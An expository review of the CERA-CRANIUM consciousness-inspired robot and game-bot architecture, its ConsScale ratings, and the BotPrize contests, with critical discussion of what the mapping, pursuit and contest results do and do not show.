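Sensors can contradict each other. The corner of a wall may deflect the sonar's ultrasound, so the robot hits a wall the sonar did not detect. The programmer can tell the system to trust the bumper more than the sonar. Another option is a mismatch percept, which signals that a reading differs from what the system expected. Mismatch percepts start with a high activation level, so they are likely to attract attention.

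The workspace continually updates each percept's activation level. The system stops processing percepts with very low levels and further develops those with high levels, until one wins and passes to the core. The others remain "implicit", the architecture's equivalent of unconscious. The robot in the example can therefore avoid the obstacle without the core receiving a percept of it.

This differs in one respect from global workspace theory, in which content becomes conscious because the brain makes it available to all the processors. In CRANIUM, every percept is available to all the processors of its workspace, whether it wins or loses, and the winner differs only in that it reaches the core. It can still affect all the processors, but only through the commands that the core sends back.

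### How the core directs attention

These commands, called context commands, each specify a region of interest, such as the part of the robot's visual field between 8 and 14 degrees. The workspaces then recalculate all their activation levels. Percepts closer to the region get higher levels, and processors that can handle highly active percepts also gain activation.

A region can have limits in time as well as space. In the simplest case, a context command contains three spatial coordinates and one time coordinate, and a percept's activation is inversely proportional to its distance from that point. The general description includes no conversion between seconds and metres, so whoever builds an agent has to choose one.

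The percepts that reach the core determine its next command, and that command influences which percepts reach the core next.

The exploration robot's core chooses its commands using a model of emotion that contains only curiosity and fear. Arrabales Moreno defines curiosity as directing attention towards something and fear as directing it away. If a processor compares two maps and finds a new area ahead, the curiosity rule points the next context command at that area.

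The robot also assesses itself. The physical layer produces a score between 0 (constant collisions) and 1 (no collisions), while the mission layer scores how quickly the map grows and how accurate it is. Progress towards a goal strengthens positive emotions and repeated failure strengthens negative ones. The core calculates the robot's overall state from the strengths of its emotions.

### From a goal to a turn of the wheels

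Percepts become more complex as they move up the layers, while behaviours start out complex at the top and are broken into simpler ones below. For example, a processor in the mission layer might propose driving to an unexplored area. Planning processors break this proposal into simple behaviours, then convert those into power levels for the two driven wheels. The exploration robot has three simple behaviours: stopping, driving forward and turning. Each command has a timestamp, so the system can discard any that have waited too long.

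Several behaviours usually compete at once. Each one has a tag with the position the robot would reach by carrying it out, and the behaviour closest to the active context gets the highest activation. Arrabales and Muñoz give the example of a game bot with an enemy on its left, which will most likely shoot to the left and postpone or discard shooting to the right. New options keep entering the competition, so the agent can abandon a movement halfway through.

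An action can start at any of three levels. A reflex involves only the physical layer. A routine part of the task also involves the mission layer, and the designers call this unconscious behaviour. They call an action conscious only if the core takes part. All three kinds of control can operate at the same time.

The robot's goals sometimes conflict. If the only way into an unexplored room is through a narrow gap, the goal of avoiding walls opposes the goal of exploring. Physical goals normally have priority, but the core can raise the activation of exploration enough to override the wall-avoidance reflex. The core's own goal is to keep the robot's overall self-assessment as high as possible, so its choice depends on how well the robot has done so far. An observer infers all these goals from how the processors interact; the system does not store them as explicit statements.

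### Mapping a simulated building

For his experiments, Arrabales Moreno used a simulated version of the Pioneer 3-DX, a commercial robot with two driven wheels. It had eight sonar sensors at the front and bumpers at the front and back. In the first task, it had to explore the inside of a building and draw a two-dimensional map.

He made the task easier by using a simulator that removed the noise from the distance sensors and gave the robot its exact position. A real robot has to estimate its position while it draws the map, which is a large part of the difficulty. He says his program was not meant to solve that problem.

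He compared three variants of the controller:

| Variant | What guides the robot | Average area mapped per second |
|---|---|---|
| CCE-1 | Reflexes only, based on the nearest object and possible impacts | 0.19 m² |
| CCE-2 | Reflexes, plus attention to the direction with the most free space | 0.29 m² |
| CCE-3 | As CCE-2, plus attention to the direction with the largest unexplored area | 0.36 m² |

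In CCE-1, the core sends no context commands and the mission layer does nothing. In CCE-2, the core activates the free-space context whenever the robot is not in danger of colliding, and the reflexes take over near an obstacle. CCE-3 adds a second context, which becomes active when the robot is not exploring new ground.

CCE-2 mapped about 53% faster than CCE-1, and CCE-3 about 24% faster than CCE-2. At these rates, mapping 20 square metres would take CCE-1 about 105 seconds and CCE-3 about 56. The robot sometimes got trapped in a room for a while because it could not plan a route through the whole building.

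Arrabales Moreno attributes the improvement to attention, which temporarily filters out information the robot cannot use. For instance, the robot ignores unexplored areas while it manoeuvres around an obstacle.

His explanation may be right, but the comparison can't confirm it. He designed CCE-1 to perform poorly, as a reference, so the first improvement was expected. The step from CCE-2 to CCE-3 is a fairer test, but it added information as well as a new context. CCE-3 has a processor that calculates where the largest unexplored area lies, and a robot with almost any architecture should map faster if it knows this and drives there. To isolate the effect of attention, he would have needed a variant with the same processors but a fixed order of priorities instead of the context commands.

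He also used the same model of emotion in all three versions, so the results don't show whether curiosity and fear helped. He reports averages without the number of runs or the variation between them, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the smaller difference is.

The experiment shows that extra control components improved mapping in this simulated building. He did not test an ordinary architecture on the same task, so the experiment doesn't show that one inspired by theories of consciousness maps better. A real building would also reintroduce noise and uncertainty about the robot's position. He says that driving slowly reduces these problems, but that real environments would require statistical methods to locate the robot.

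### Following another robot

In the second task, a robot had to follow another Pioneer, steered by a person, at a constant, safe distance. The pursuer's controller, CC-Chaser, resembled the exploration controller but also used a camera with a 90-degree field of view. To simplify recognition, Arrabales Moreno had CC-Chaser treat any moving red object as another robot.

The camera showed the direction of the target but not its distance. The sonar measured distances but could not distinguish a robot from a wall. CC-Chaser therefore had to combine them:

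1. It divides each camera image into 64 segments and makes a simple percept from each, with a time, a position, a colour and any motion.
2. The active context favours percepts that are red and moving. If two neighbouring segments fit, an aggregator merges them into one visual percept.
3. The system matches this percept with a sonar reading from the same moment and direction. In the thesis's example, the sonar sensor at 10 degrees measures 2,493 millimetres, so the combined percept represents a red object about two and a half metres away.
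4. The mission layer generates a movement in that direction.

Context also reduces computation. CC-Chaser calculates basic properties such as colour for every segment but fully processes only the selected region, much as people see fine detail only with the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina. An image and an echo may take different amounts of time to process, so the system compares their time tags, which show when the sensors recorded them. It can therefore match them even if one arrives late.

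CC-Chaser kept following the target as long as the person driving the target did not try to escape. Arrabales Moreno gives no success rate or figures for how well CC-Chaser kept its distance. He also doesn't compare it with a version that lacks sonar or attention, so this experiment shows less than the mapping task about what each component contributes. It does show that the architecture can combine two senses well enough to follow a cooperative target.

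He aimed to show that the architecture could combine the senses, and he says that robust pursuit would need much more precise pattern recognition. As described, CC-Chaser would presumably have followed a rolling red ball just as readily.

### Which ConsScale skills the robots used

The thesis rates the game bot CC-Bot2 on ConsScale but neither of the robots, although their behaviour matches several of the scale's skills. Avoiding an obstacle after a bump is a fixed reflex (CS2,1), and favouring red, moving percepts selects relevant sensory information (CS3,3). Following a target is one of the standard examples of CS4,2. The position tags represent where objects are relative to the agent (CS4,5). The exploration robot also pursues several goals (CS5,2), and its overall self-assessment resembles CS6,1.

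Even so, the robots would probably rank at level 2. Arrabales Moreno placed CC-Bot2 there because it could not choose what to store in memory (CS3,7), and the robots use the same kind of working memory. He also doesn't describe any way for the robots to acquire new reflexes (CS3,1). If so, CCE-1 and CCE-3 are at the same level, although CCE-3 maps almost twice as fast. The scale was not meant to rate performance on one task, so faster mapping does not in itself raise a robot's level.

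The architecture would be well suited to testing the order of the skills. A researcher could remove the component behind a lower skill and see whether a higher skill that supposedly depends on it disappears. If CC-Chaser could still follow its target without a level 3 skill, for example, that would be evidence against requiring that skill first. The published experiments did not do this. The mapping task comes closest, but it compares speeds and doesn't test whether individual skills are present.

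### What the robot would see if it were conscious

The core receives percepts that the lower layers have put together, never raw sensor data. A percept, such as a red object two and a half metres away, has a place in the outside world. Arrabales Moreno calls these percepts "artificial qualia". He suggests that treating percepts as things located in the world, instead of inspecting the data behind them, could be the basis for creating such qualia in a machine.

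These percepts only model what the machine *would* experience if it were conscious, and he doesn't claim that it has any experiences. Such a model can still be right or wrong about content, and he tested it by comparing the system's percepts with what a person reported seeing. For this he used a reduced version of the architecture, CC-Observer, with a simulated camera, one workspace and no ability to act. It had two specialised processors, one for finding white objects and one for detecting movement from changes in the pixels. A display marked the objects in red and the direction of movement in black. CC-Observer and one human volunteer saw three scenes:

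| Scene | The person's report | CC-Observer's display |
|---|---|---|
| A white object at rest | A white object on the floor, near the centre | The object, but no floor |
| A white object moving in a straight line | A round object moving steadily | The object and its direction, but not its steady speed |
| Two fixed white dots flashing in turn | One ball moving constantly from side to side | Movement to the left and right, but with gaps |

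The third scene is a well-known illusion in which people see flashing dots as a single moving object because the brain fills in the movement between flashes. Each dot appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 50. CC-Observer marked movement in both directions because its working memory kept percepts for 500 milliseconds, long enough to compare one flash with the next. The marks disappeared if the memory was shorter than the blank interval. CC-Observer represented nothing during the blank intervals, so it did not reproduce the continuous movement that the person reported.

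The partial matches in the first two scenes are weak evidence, since Arrabales Moreno had programmed CC-Observer to detect white objects and movement. The mismatch in the third scene is more informative because it reveals something the model lacks. He concludes that the system needs percepts based on expectations, which strongly influence what people see. With that addition, CC-Observer might well display one ball moving smoothly from side to side. Its display would then match what the person saw, but whether CC-Observer saw anything would still be an open question.

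## Behavioural tests for bots in shooting games

Before testing an agent's behaviour, evaluators must translate ConsScale's generic skills into things the agent might do in its own domain. Arrabales and colleagues, who designed the scale, did this for bots in first-person shooters, games in which each player sees a virtual battlefield through the eyes of an armed character. They presented the tests in 2009 and revised them for a chapter of *Believable Bots* (2012), edited by Philip Hingston.

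The tests are for deathmatches, in which each player tries to kill as many of the others as possible in a set time. The designers used Unreal Tournament 2004, where people and bots can play in the same match.

### From skills to behaviour

The translation takes four steps:

1. List what the bot can sense: other players, obstacles, weapons, ammunition and health packs (items that restore health).
2. List what it can do: move, jump, run, turn, cause damage, fire and send chat messages.
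3. Rewrite each skill in these terms. Evaluating performance on a single goal (CS4,3), for example, becomes evaluating one's own performance in combat.
4. Attach a behavioural pattern, meaning something the bot would do in a match if it had the skill.

The bot does not have to represent the game in the same terms, because the lists only serve an observer who watches from outside. These are examples from six levels:

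| Level | Skill in the game | Behavioural pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Using its own state, such as its health, to learn suitable behaviour (CS3,2) | Looks for health packs when its health is low |
| 4 | Evaluating its own performance in combat (CS4,3) | Stops running away if this does not reduce the damage it takes |
| 5 | Switching between tasks, pursuing several goals and evaluating its progress on them (CS5,1 to CS5,3) | Breaks off a fight to heal, then resumes the attack |
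| 6 | Assessing its overall state, adapting to it and representing the resulting emotion (CS6,1 to CS6,3) | Avoids all risks when its health is very low and it can find no health packs |
| 8 | Modelling other players as selves with intentions (CS8,1) | Predicts an enemy's escape route and blocks it |
| 9 | Machiavellian strategies (CS9,1) | Sets an ambush |

A bot gets no credit for abilities that the game provides. Every character can use guns and vehicles, so tool use (CS7,7) requires something more inventive, such as sheltering behind a barrel.

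Some of the 48 skills share a pattern, so there are only 38 patterns. At level 7, one pattern covers six of the eight skills. To show this pattern, the bot has to act on a rich model of itself, for instance by attacking in a way that it has imagined rather than learned from rewards. An evaluator who finds one such attack convincing could therefore credit the bot with all six skills, including self-recognition.

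Some patterns also overlap between levels. Leaving a fight to fetch ammunition and then returning is evidence of basic planning, a level 4 skill, but doing the same to heal is evidence of three level 5 skills. Healing does not obviously require a more advanced mind than rearming.

The patterns for the four skills that concern mental content (CS5,6; CS6,6; CS7,8; and CS8,6) are not visible at all, because they describe what goes on inside the bot. For CS8,6, for example, the bot might represent the fact that it is attacking a player who is usually scared of it. Since CS5,6 is a level 5 skill, an evaluator who only watches the match cannot confirm any level above 4.

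Even level 3 is doubtful. A bot counts as choosing what to store in memory (CS3,7) if it goes straight to a health pack it remembers, but a bot that stored everything it saw would do the same.

### The bots that the designers rated

In 2009, the designers made their first ratings, using three bots they had written for a later game, Unreal Tournament 3. They could watch a match or play in it, and a separate display showed them the bots' internal states. Reactive-Bot had only fixed reflexes, such as backing away when it bumped into another bot. Adaptive-Bot started with only that reflex and learned others, such as running to a safer place when it took more damage. Attentional-Bot could also pay attention to other bots, class them as friends or enemies, and escape from attacks.

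For the 2012 chapter, they rated the three best entries in the 2010 BotPrize, a contest in which judges try to tell bots from human players. These were their own CC-Bot2, ICE-2010 from Ritsumeikan University in Japan, and UT^2 from the University of Texas at Austin. ICE-2010 used evolved neural networks to choose weapons and attack. UT^2 also fought with evolved networks, and when it got stuck, it replayed short stretches of movement recorded from human players.

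| Bot | Version of the skill list | Level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive-Bot | 2009 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Adaptive-Bot | 2009 | 3 | 2.22 |
| Attentional-Bot | 2009 | 3 | 2.38 |
| ICE-2010 | 2011 | 2 | 0.26 |
| UT^2 | 2011 | 2 | Between 0.18 and 0.26 |
| CC-Bot2 | 2011 | 2 | Between 0.18 and 0.26 |

None of the contest bots had all the level 3 skills, so they rank below Adaptive-Bot, a program built to illustrate level 3. This is mainly because the skill list changed. Adaptive-Bot had both of the level 3 skills defined in 2009 and none from level 4, so it has only two of the seven level 3 skills in the later list. Under that list it would drop to level 2, with a score below 0.2.

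ConsScale's designers thank the teams behind ICE-2010 and UT^2 for information about their bots, but describe no matches in which they tested the patterns one by one. Although behavioural tests were available, the designers may have relied largely on what they knew about the bots' designs.

CC-Bot2 also did worse in the chapter than in the thesis, where it had six of the seven level 3 skills and a score of 0.51. Five of those skills alone would give a score of about 0.26 or more. The chapter puts CC-Bot2 below ICE-2010 both in score and at level 3, so it can have had at most four of them. The skill list was the same, so the designers must have changed their minds about at least two skills.

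The thesis rating was a simplified evaluation, which the designers expect to be optimistic. The lower score may be due to more specific criteria, or the same people may have judged the same bot differently the second time.

### Ratings and human-like play

The designers expected bots with more cognitive skills to seem more human. But of the three bots, ICE-2010 scored highest on ConsScale and the contest judges found it the least human-like. The designers reply that the score rewards a bot for filling the lower levels first. They compare the level scores instead, because they think the exponential form of the final score would distort a correlation.

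The exponential cannot explain the reversal, however, because it never changes the order of the bots. ICE-2010 comes first because level 3 weighs much more than the levels above it. CC-Bot2 and UT^2 did better at levels 4, 5 and 6, which fits the judges' ranking. But there are only three bots, and two have nearly identical profiles, so the fit could easily be chance.

The designers also asked some of the judges which behavioural patterns they had taken into account. Most of the patterns they chose were from levels 4 to 6, and a few were from level 10. This supports the designers' explanation to some extent, but the judges chose from a ready-made list afterwards and may have picked behaviours they had not thought about while playing.

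The judges considered the list appropriate but found most of the patterns hard to assess while playing. In another chapter of Hingston's book, Julian Togelius and colleagues argue that taking part in a game distorts an observer's judgement, and that in many games someone who only watches could judge more fairly. They analysed a contest in which bystanders judged how human-like players of Super Mario Bros. were. ConsScale's patterns would suit this approach, since an observer could replay a recorded match and look for one pattern at a time.

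The scale also does not account for typical human mistakes. Good shooting accuracy counts as evidence that a bot represents where objects are (CS4,5), but a program that receives exact positions from the game can aim well without much of a mind. Perfect aim may even reveal that it is a bot. The designers acknowledge this omission and that the right balance between perfect accuracy and poor play is an open problem.

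### What a deathmatch cannot show

The designers consider a shooting game too simple for testing levels 9 to 11, but their table of patterns still includes those levels. Groups of organised bots might show hints of a culture, and a bot might build a secure base out of movable objects. A level 11 bot would hold several convincing conversations by chat while fighting effectively.

They do not think this limit matters for judging how human a bot seems, since nobody expects such feats in a shooting game. It does matter for a ConsScale rating, because neither a bot nor a human player could complete level 9 if an evaluator judged them only by their play, whatever else they can do.

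The game also limits what can be tested at lower levels. Collaborating with others is a level 8 skill, but a deathmatch gives players little reason to do so. Part of the pattern for CS3,6, a level 3 skill, is not attacking friends, and in a deathmatch everyone is an opponent. Improvising shields and barricades requires a map with movable objects. Several of the highest skills depend on chat, which the BotPrize organisers disabled or modified. Such skills should be marked "untested", but the scoring formulas have no such option and count them as missing.

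The designers suggest testing self-recognition with some variant of the mirror test, but concede that such tests are hard to stage in a shooter. One likely reason is that a bot does not see the game as a person does. It receives its position and health directly from the software, so it never has to work out which character it is. It also could not detect a reflection unless a programmer had added reflections to the things it can sense.

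Arrabales and colleagues point out that a bot's profile will change as it learns. They see this as an opportunity to track its development, but it also means that a rating is only valid for the time it was made.

The pattern for the skill of acquiring new reflexes (CS3,1) is very simple. The bot does things that improve its results, such as shooting at other players when it detects them. If it already does this in the first match the evaluator sees, it may have learned to, or a programmer may have written the rule. To tell which, the evaluator would need to compare the bot's behaviour before and after it had a chance to learn.

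### Scripts that pass the tests

People are good at attributing mental states to others, and Arrabales and colleagues warn that observers will tend to attribute them to bots that have none. They recommend protocols such as the BotPrize to make assessments more accurate. The contest provides a useful comparison with human players, but it only tests whether judges mistake a bot for a person, not whether a bot that avoids danger has assessed its own state, as level 6 requires.

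A programmer could produce every behaviour in the table of examples with a short rule:

- If health is below 30%, go to the nearest health pack.
- If three seconds of running away have not reduced the damage, turn and fight.
- After healing, go back to the last enemy.
- If health is low and there are no health packs, keep away from other players.
- If an enemy flees, calculate its shortest way out and go there.
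- If no enemy is in sight, wait beside a doorway.

An observer who took these behaviours at face value would credit the bot with ten skills, the highest at level 9. If the bot also had a fixed reflex, it would still rank only at level 2 and score about 0.19, because each level requires all the levels below it.

But this protection depends on strict tests at the lower levels, and the seven level 3 patterns are just as easy to script. They include not shooting at walls while fleeing and ignoring unneeded ammunition during a fight. A bot with a rule for each pattern would reach level 3, a level that none of the three contest bots reached.

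A bot may also be able to pass high-level tests without the lower skills, although the designers advise evaluators to prevent this where possible. In the shooter version of the scale, a bot has the skill of passing the Turing test (CS10,2) if it passes an adapted test like the BotPrize. According to UT Austin, UT^2 achieved a humanness rating of 52% in the 2012 contest, while the human players averaged 40%. The designers had placed the 2010 version of UT^2 at level 2. The bot may have improved by 2012, but it could pass for human without having most of the skills between levels 2 and 10.

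### Does inspection solve the problem?

The designers also inspect the bot's architecture, so that pre-programmed routines cannot inflate its rating. This works in simple cases, where anyone who reads the code can see that an ambush comes only from a rule about doorways. Inspection would also reveal that UT^2 gets unstuck by replaying human movements, which an observer could mistake for planning.

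Checking that the required components exist is not enough, though. Conscious-Robots' *ConsScale Calculator for First-Person Shooter Video Game Bots* is an online form in which the rater selects the bot's components in one step and its behavioural patterns in another. A bot could have a working model of its opponents and still set ambushes by the doorway rule. It would then have both the component and the behaviour, but the component would not cause the behaviour.

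It is also unclear which routines should count as cheating. CC-Bot2 flees, chases and backs away from collisions because its programmers wrote a small program for each action. An evaluator who rejected everything written in advance would deny CC-Bot2 much of its credit, while one who accepted all of it would also have to pass the six rules above. Evolved neural networks avoid this problem because nobody wrote their routines, but they have no labelled part that an evaluator could identify as self-assessment or a model of others.

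An evaluator could learn more by changing something and seeing how the bot reacts. If health packs began to cause harm, a bot that learns from experience should eventually avoid them, while one with a fixed rule would keep collecting them. The evaluator could also switch off the bot's model of other players. If the bot still blocked escape routes, it did not need that model to do so. The designers could already activate components selectively in the software behind their 2009 bots.

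## The CC-Bot2 game bot and the BotPrize contest

Outsiders tested CC-Bot2 more thoroughly than any other agent built on CERA-CRANIUM. In the 2010 BotPrize, human players judged whether it was a person or a program, and they judged rival bots and each other in the same matches. Nobody had compared the team's robots with people or with other teams' machines in this way.

### From robots to Unreal Tournament

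CC-Bot2 and its predecessor, CC-Bot1, play Unreal Tournament 2004 through Pogamut, a toolkit that connects bots to the game. The lowest layer of CERA-CRANIUM turns Pogamut's messages into sensor readings and the bot's chosen actions into Pogamut commands. The bots need much less processing to build a percept than the exploration robot, which had to infer from sonar echoes that an object was in front of it. Pogamut's messages already describe what is happening, such as "player appeared in my field of view".

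CC-Bot1 ran on Microsoft's .NET platform, but the Pogamut toolkit is written in Java, so the team had to translate it. Mixing the two caused technical problems. For CC-Bot2, Arrabales and Muñoz used Java throughout. The team also increased the number of specialised processors from 6 to 20 and the kinds of percept from 5 to 17.

| Purpose | CC-Bot2's processors |
|---|---|
| Detection | Attacks, enemies, obstacles (two methods), being stuck, reaching a destination, losing sight of a player, restarting after death |
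| Movement | Avoiding obstacles, jumping over them, backing away after a collision, going to a point, wandering at random, directing the gaze, combining gaze with movement |
| Combat | Choosing a weapon, choosing a target, chasing a player, running away from certain players, keeping enemies at a distance |

The core layer contains the attention mechanism and some simple rules. It scores a percept as positive if it indicates progress towards a goal and as negative if it indicates a setback, such as an attack. The bot approaches positive things, moves away from negative ones and turns to face neutral ones.

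Arrabales Moreno calls this scoring emotional, but Arrabales and Muñoz say they had not yet added a model of emotions, episodic memory, learning mechanisms or a model of the self. The lack of learning is hard to reconcile with the ConsScale rating, in which Arrabales Moreno credits CC-Bot2 with both trial-and-error and reinforcement learning.

### Under fire with low health

Suppose an enemy shoots at CC-Bot2 when its health is already low. The descriptions of its processors and percepts suggest roughly this sequence:

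1. Pogamut reports a drop in health, and the attack detector posts a "being damaged" percept.
2. The enemy detector combines this percept with any visible player who could be responsible, and posts "enemy attacking". The bot may also form the percept "I am in trouble", which represents a situation that could lead to its death.
3. These percepts compete with others in the mission workspace. If "enemy attacking" wins, it reaches the core, which scores it as negative and points the active context at the attacker.
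4. Several processors respond at once. One chooses the attacker as a target and generates a firing action. Others turn this into aiming and shooting, generate movements to dodge the enemy's fire, or propose running away.
5. The bot carries out the action with the highest activation. Dodging takes priority over random wandering.

The bot may shoot in one cycle and flee in the next. If it escapes, none of the processors in the table will send it to a health pack, so unless an unlisted processor does, the bot can only find one by chance. Looking for health packs when health is low is a level 3 pattern in the game version of ConsScale.

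### CC-Bot1's game scores

The team first compared CC-Bot1 with three other bots in ten deathmatches, after two practice matches in which the bots could learn. One opponent followed fixed rules, a second used Q-learning (a form of reinforcement learning), and the third combined Q-learning with an expert system.

| Bot | Average number of kills |
|---|---|
| Rule-based | 19.2 |
| CC-Bot1 | 18.3 |
| Q-learning with an expert system | 11.3 |
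| Q-learning | 5.2 |

The team wanted an average player, because judges are unlikely to take a bot for a person if it plays too well or too badly. The scores are little evidence of whether CC-Bot1 seemed human, though, and the rule-based bot scored slightly better without any workspaces. The team found that CC-Bot1 often made poor decisions, and blamed this mostly on its lack of complex learning. CC-Bot1 entered the 2009 BotPrize but did not qualify for the final, so there are no judges' verdicts on it.

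### The judging gun

The BotPrize began in 2008. *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) describes the original format, in which each judge played a ten-minute match against one bot and one person and then rated both. A bot had to convince four of the five judges that it was human, and none convinced more than two. Judges and human players said that bots gave themselves away by getting stuck, shooting very accurately, forgetting about opponents and apparently failing to plan.

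For 2010, Hingston made judging part of the game. Every player, human or bot, carries a gun with one firing mode for opponents the player believes to be bots and another for opponents the player believes to be human:

- A correct judgement kills the opponent and earns 10 points, compared with 1 point for an ordinary kill.
- A wrong judgement kills the shooter and costs 10 points.
- The gun works only once on each opponent in a match, so a player cannot try one mode and then the other.
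- Both modes look and sound the same, so bystanders learn nothing from a shot.

The 2010 final consisted of twelve 15-minute matches. The organisers gave all players random names. A player's humanness ratio is the share of judgements in which it was rated human. To pass, a bot had to score above 50% and higher than the least human-seeming person. If no bot passed, the bot with the highest ratio won.

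Comparing a bot's ratio with those of the human players is more informative than checking whether it reaches 50%. If judges could not tell bots from people at all, both groups would have about the same ratio, but that ratio could be 30% or 70%, depending on how suspicious the judges were.

### The 2010 result

Eleven teams entered, and five bots appeared in the results of the final, held in Copenhagen in August. *UT^2*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, lists the ratios of all the players. The vote counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

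| Player | Type | Humanness ratio | "Human" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mads Frost | Human | 80.0% | |
| Simon and Will Lucas | Human | 59.1% | |
| Ben Weber | Human | 48.3% | |
| Nicola Beume | Human | 47.1% | |
| Minh Tran | Human | 42.3% | |
| Gordon Calleja | Human | 38.1% | |
| Mike Preuss | Human | 35.5% | |
| CC-Bot2 | Bot | 31.8% | 14 of 44 |
| UT^2 | Bot | 27.3% | 9 of 33 |
| ICE-2010 | Bot | 23.3% | 7 of 30 |
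| Discordia | Bot | 17.8% | 8 of 45 |
| w00t | Bot | 9.3% | 4 of 43 |

CC-Bot2 won the contest without passing the test. In their report, Arrabales and Muñoz emphasise that it scored less than four percentage points below the least human-seeming person. The human players averaged much higher, at 50%. Some of them admitted afterwards that they had sometimes pretended to be bots so that other judges would shoot them in the wrong mode and lose points. This probably lowered the human ratios and made the gap look smaller than it was.

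CC-Bot2 led UT^2 so narrowly that the two bots would have tied if two of CC-Bot2's 14 "human" votes had gone the other way. Half of those 14 votes came from one judge, Ben Weber, who cast 19 of the 42 votes that mistook a bot for a person.

Without Weber's votes, UT^2 would have won. Weber could judge each bot at most twelve times, once per match, so other judges made at least 32 of the 44 judgements of CC-Bot2. Only seven of those called it human, a ratio of at most 22%. UT^2 also received seven "human" votes from the other judges, but out of at most 31 judgements, a ratio of at least 23%. Arrabales Moreno considers CC-Bot2's result very significant because it received more judgements than the average bot (44 against 39), but 44 is still too few to separate first place from second.

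However, CC-Bot2's success was probably not just luck. Fountas, Gamez and Fidjeland report in *A Neuronal Global Workspace for Human-like Control of a Computer Game Character* that CERA-CRANIUM won another contest for human-like bots in 2011.

### Two bots pass in 2012

Two bots passed 50% in 2012. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report in *BotPrize 2012 Champion* that MirrorBot scored 52.2% and UT^2 51.9%, well ahead of the next bot's 36.0%. The human players averaged about 40%, and only two of the four scored above 50%, according to New Atlas.

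MirrorBot received 23 judgements and UT^2 received 27, even fewer than the bots received in 2010, so each would have fallen below 50% if one fewer had been "human". But MirrorBot won again in 2014, so chance alone is unlikely to explain its success.

UT^2 checks a list of behaviours in a fixed order of priority and runs the first one whose conditions are met. Getting unstuck comes first, followed by actions such as picking up a dropped weapon, judging an opponent and fighting.

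The team evolved the neural network that controls UT^2 in combat by starting with very simple networks, letting them fight the game's own bots, and keeping and mutating those that dealt more damage, took less and bumped into fewer walls. By 2012, UT^2 used its recordings of human movement to explore maps as well as to get unstuck. The recordings came from people who had run around the same map without opponents.

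It is unclear how much of UT^2's human-like fighting came from evolution. In the University of Texas at Austin's *UT^2 Game Bot Judged More Human than Humans*, Risto Miikkulainen says that a network evolved to fight well also behaved much as people do. But Schrum and colleagues write that evolved behaviour is generally not human-like on its own, so they restricted the network. For example, UT^2 is not allowed to back into a wall, and its aim gets worse when it or its target is moving. They based such restrictions on their own knowledge of what players find human-like.

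The Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu programmed MirrorBot to imitate other players. It looks for an opponent who does not seem dangerous, records how that player aims, moves, jumps, crouches and shoots, and replays the recording. It swaps left and right, as a mirror does, and keeps a constant distance. The paper *MirrorBot* argues that this mirroring helped the bot seem human, probably because, when the opponent is a person, the copied movements are human and respond to what that person has just done.

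### Did the workspaces win the contest?

Arrabales and Muñoz say that CC-Bot2 differed from the other entries mainly in its consciousness-inspired mechanism for selecting what to attend to. To credit the win to this mechanism, we would need to see how CC-Bot2 performs without it. The five bots in the 2010 final did not include a version of CC-Bot2 with the same processors but no workspaces, and CC-Bot2's rivals differed from it in many other ways.

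CC-Bot1 had the same architecture as CC-Bot2 but did not reach the final. For CC-Bot2, the team fixed technical problems and added many processors and percepts. Some of the new processors address faults that people had noticed in earlier bots, such as getting stuck. Others let the bot jump over obstacles or look in one direction while running in another. A conventional bot could have all of these abilities too.

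UT^2's success in 2012 shows that a bot can pass the BotPrize with a fixed list of priorities instead of a global workspace. NeuroBot, another entry that year, had a global workspace, which Fountas and colleagues built from simulated neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as neurons in the brain do. It scored 26.1%, half the winners' score. This result gives no support to the idea that global workspaces make a bot seem human, but it doesn't show that they are useless, since NeuroBot may have lacked good behaviours to choose from.

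A proper test would use two copies of CC-Bot2 with identical processors, one choosing actions through its workspaces and the other by fixed priorities. Reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would require roughly 300 judgements of each bot, about seven times as many as CC-Bot2 received in 2010.

### A level 10 test that a simple bot can pass

The 2012 result also creates a problem for ConsScale, because its game version counts passing a test like the BotPrize as a level 10 skill (CS10,2). Arrabales and colleagues assign the same behavioural pattern to another level 10 skill, accurate verbal report (CS10,1). The pattern also includes conversation through the game's chat, but the BotPrize restricted chat, so passing the contest can't be evidence of the verbal skill.

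If a bot's only other skill is fixed reflexes, crediting it with CS10,2 for passing the contest barely raises its score, and the cumulative requirement keeps it at level 2. UT^2 and MirrorBot may have had more skills, but passing the contest did not show that they did.

A defender of the scale could argue that the cumulative requirement worked as intended here. A bot that replays recorded movements can fool judges for a few minutes without having a human-like mind, and the requirement prevents it from getting a high rating for one impressive result.

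But the rule would treat an agent with a much richer mind the same way if it lacked a single level 3 skill. The result is sensible here because high-level skills don't count when a lower one is missing, whether or not the high-level test was any good, so the result isn't evidence that the levels are in the right order.

The result counts more clearly against the test, since the designers wanted high-level tests to require nearly all the lower skills. If UT^2 passed without those skills, either the dependencies between skills are wrong or the BotPrize does not test a level 10 ability. The second is more plausible. Hingston says the BotPrize tests whether a bot can appear human, whereas Turing's original proposal was a test of intelligence.

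Arrabales Moreno's own prediction would also put the BotPrize several levels below its place at level 10. He expected that a version of CC-Bot at around level 4 or 5 could in theory pass a Turing test adapted to video games, and that only a more demanding Turing test would require level 10.

Moving it there would remove the contradiction, but even level 4 might be too high. UT^2 breaks off a fight to pick up a valuable item. This looks like the planning or task switching of levels 4 and 5, but a fixed list of priorities is enough to produce it. An evaluator would have to test the 2012 winners skill by skill to find out whether they had the abilities of those levels.

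## What reviewers made of the scale, and how it would rate language models

Responses to ConsScale from outside the Madrid group are scattered and mostly brief. The BotPrize judges assessed a bot that the scale's designers had built, but not the scale itself. Gamez (2008) surveyed machine consciousness just too early to discuss ConsScale. The consciousness researchers Anil Seth and Owen Holland commented on the 2009 paper in which Arrabales and colleagues compared ways of measuring consciousness. The designers thank them for their critique but do not say what it was.

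At least one outsider used the scale. In December 2009, Doan placed Pentti Haikonen's planned machine "at about 6 o'clock" on the radar chart, between the axes for levels 6 and 7. This agrees well with the designers' rating of level 6 plus several level 7 skills. But Doan listed no skills and calculated no score, and the article appeared on the website that hosts the scale, so it is more an illustration than an independent evaluation.

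Doan also read more into the chart than its designers intended. Doan writes that if consciousness comes in degrees, this position puts the machine below young toddlers and possibly on a par with animals that people suspect of being minimally conscious. The designers meant to rate abilities, but a chart of "levels of consciousness" is easily read this way.

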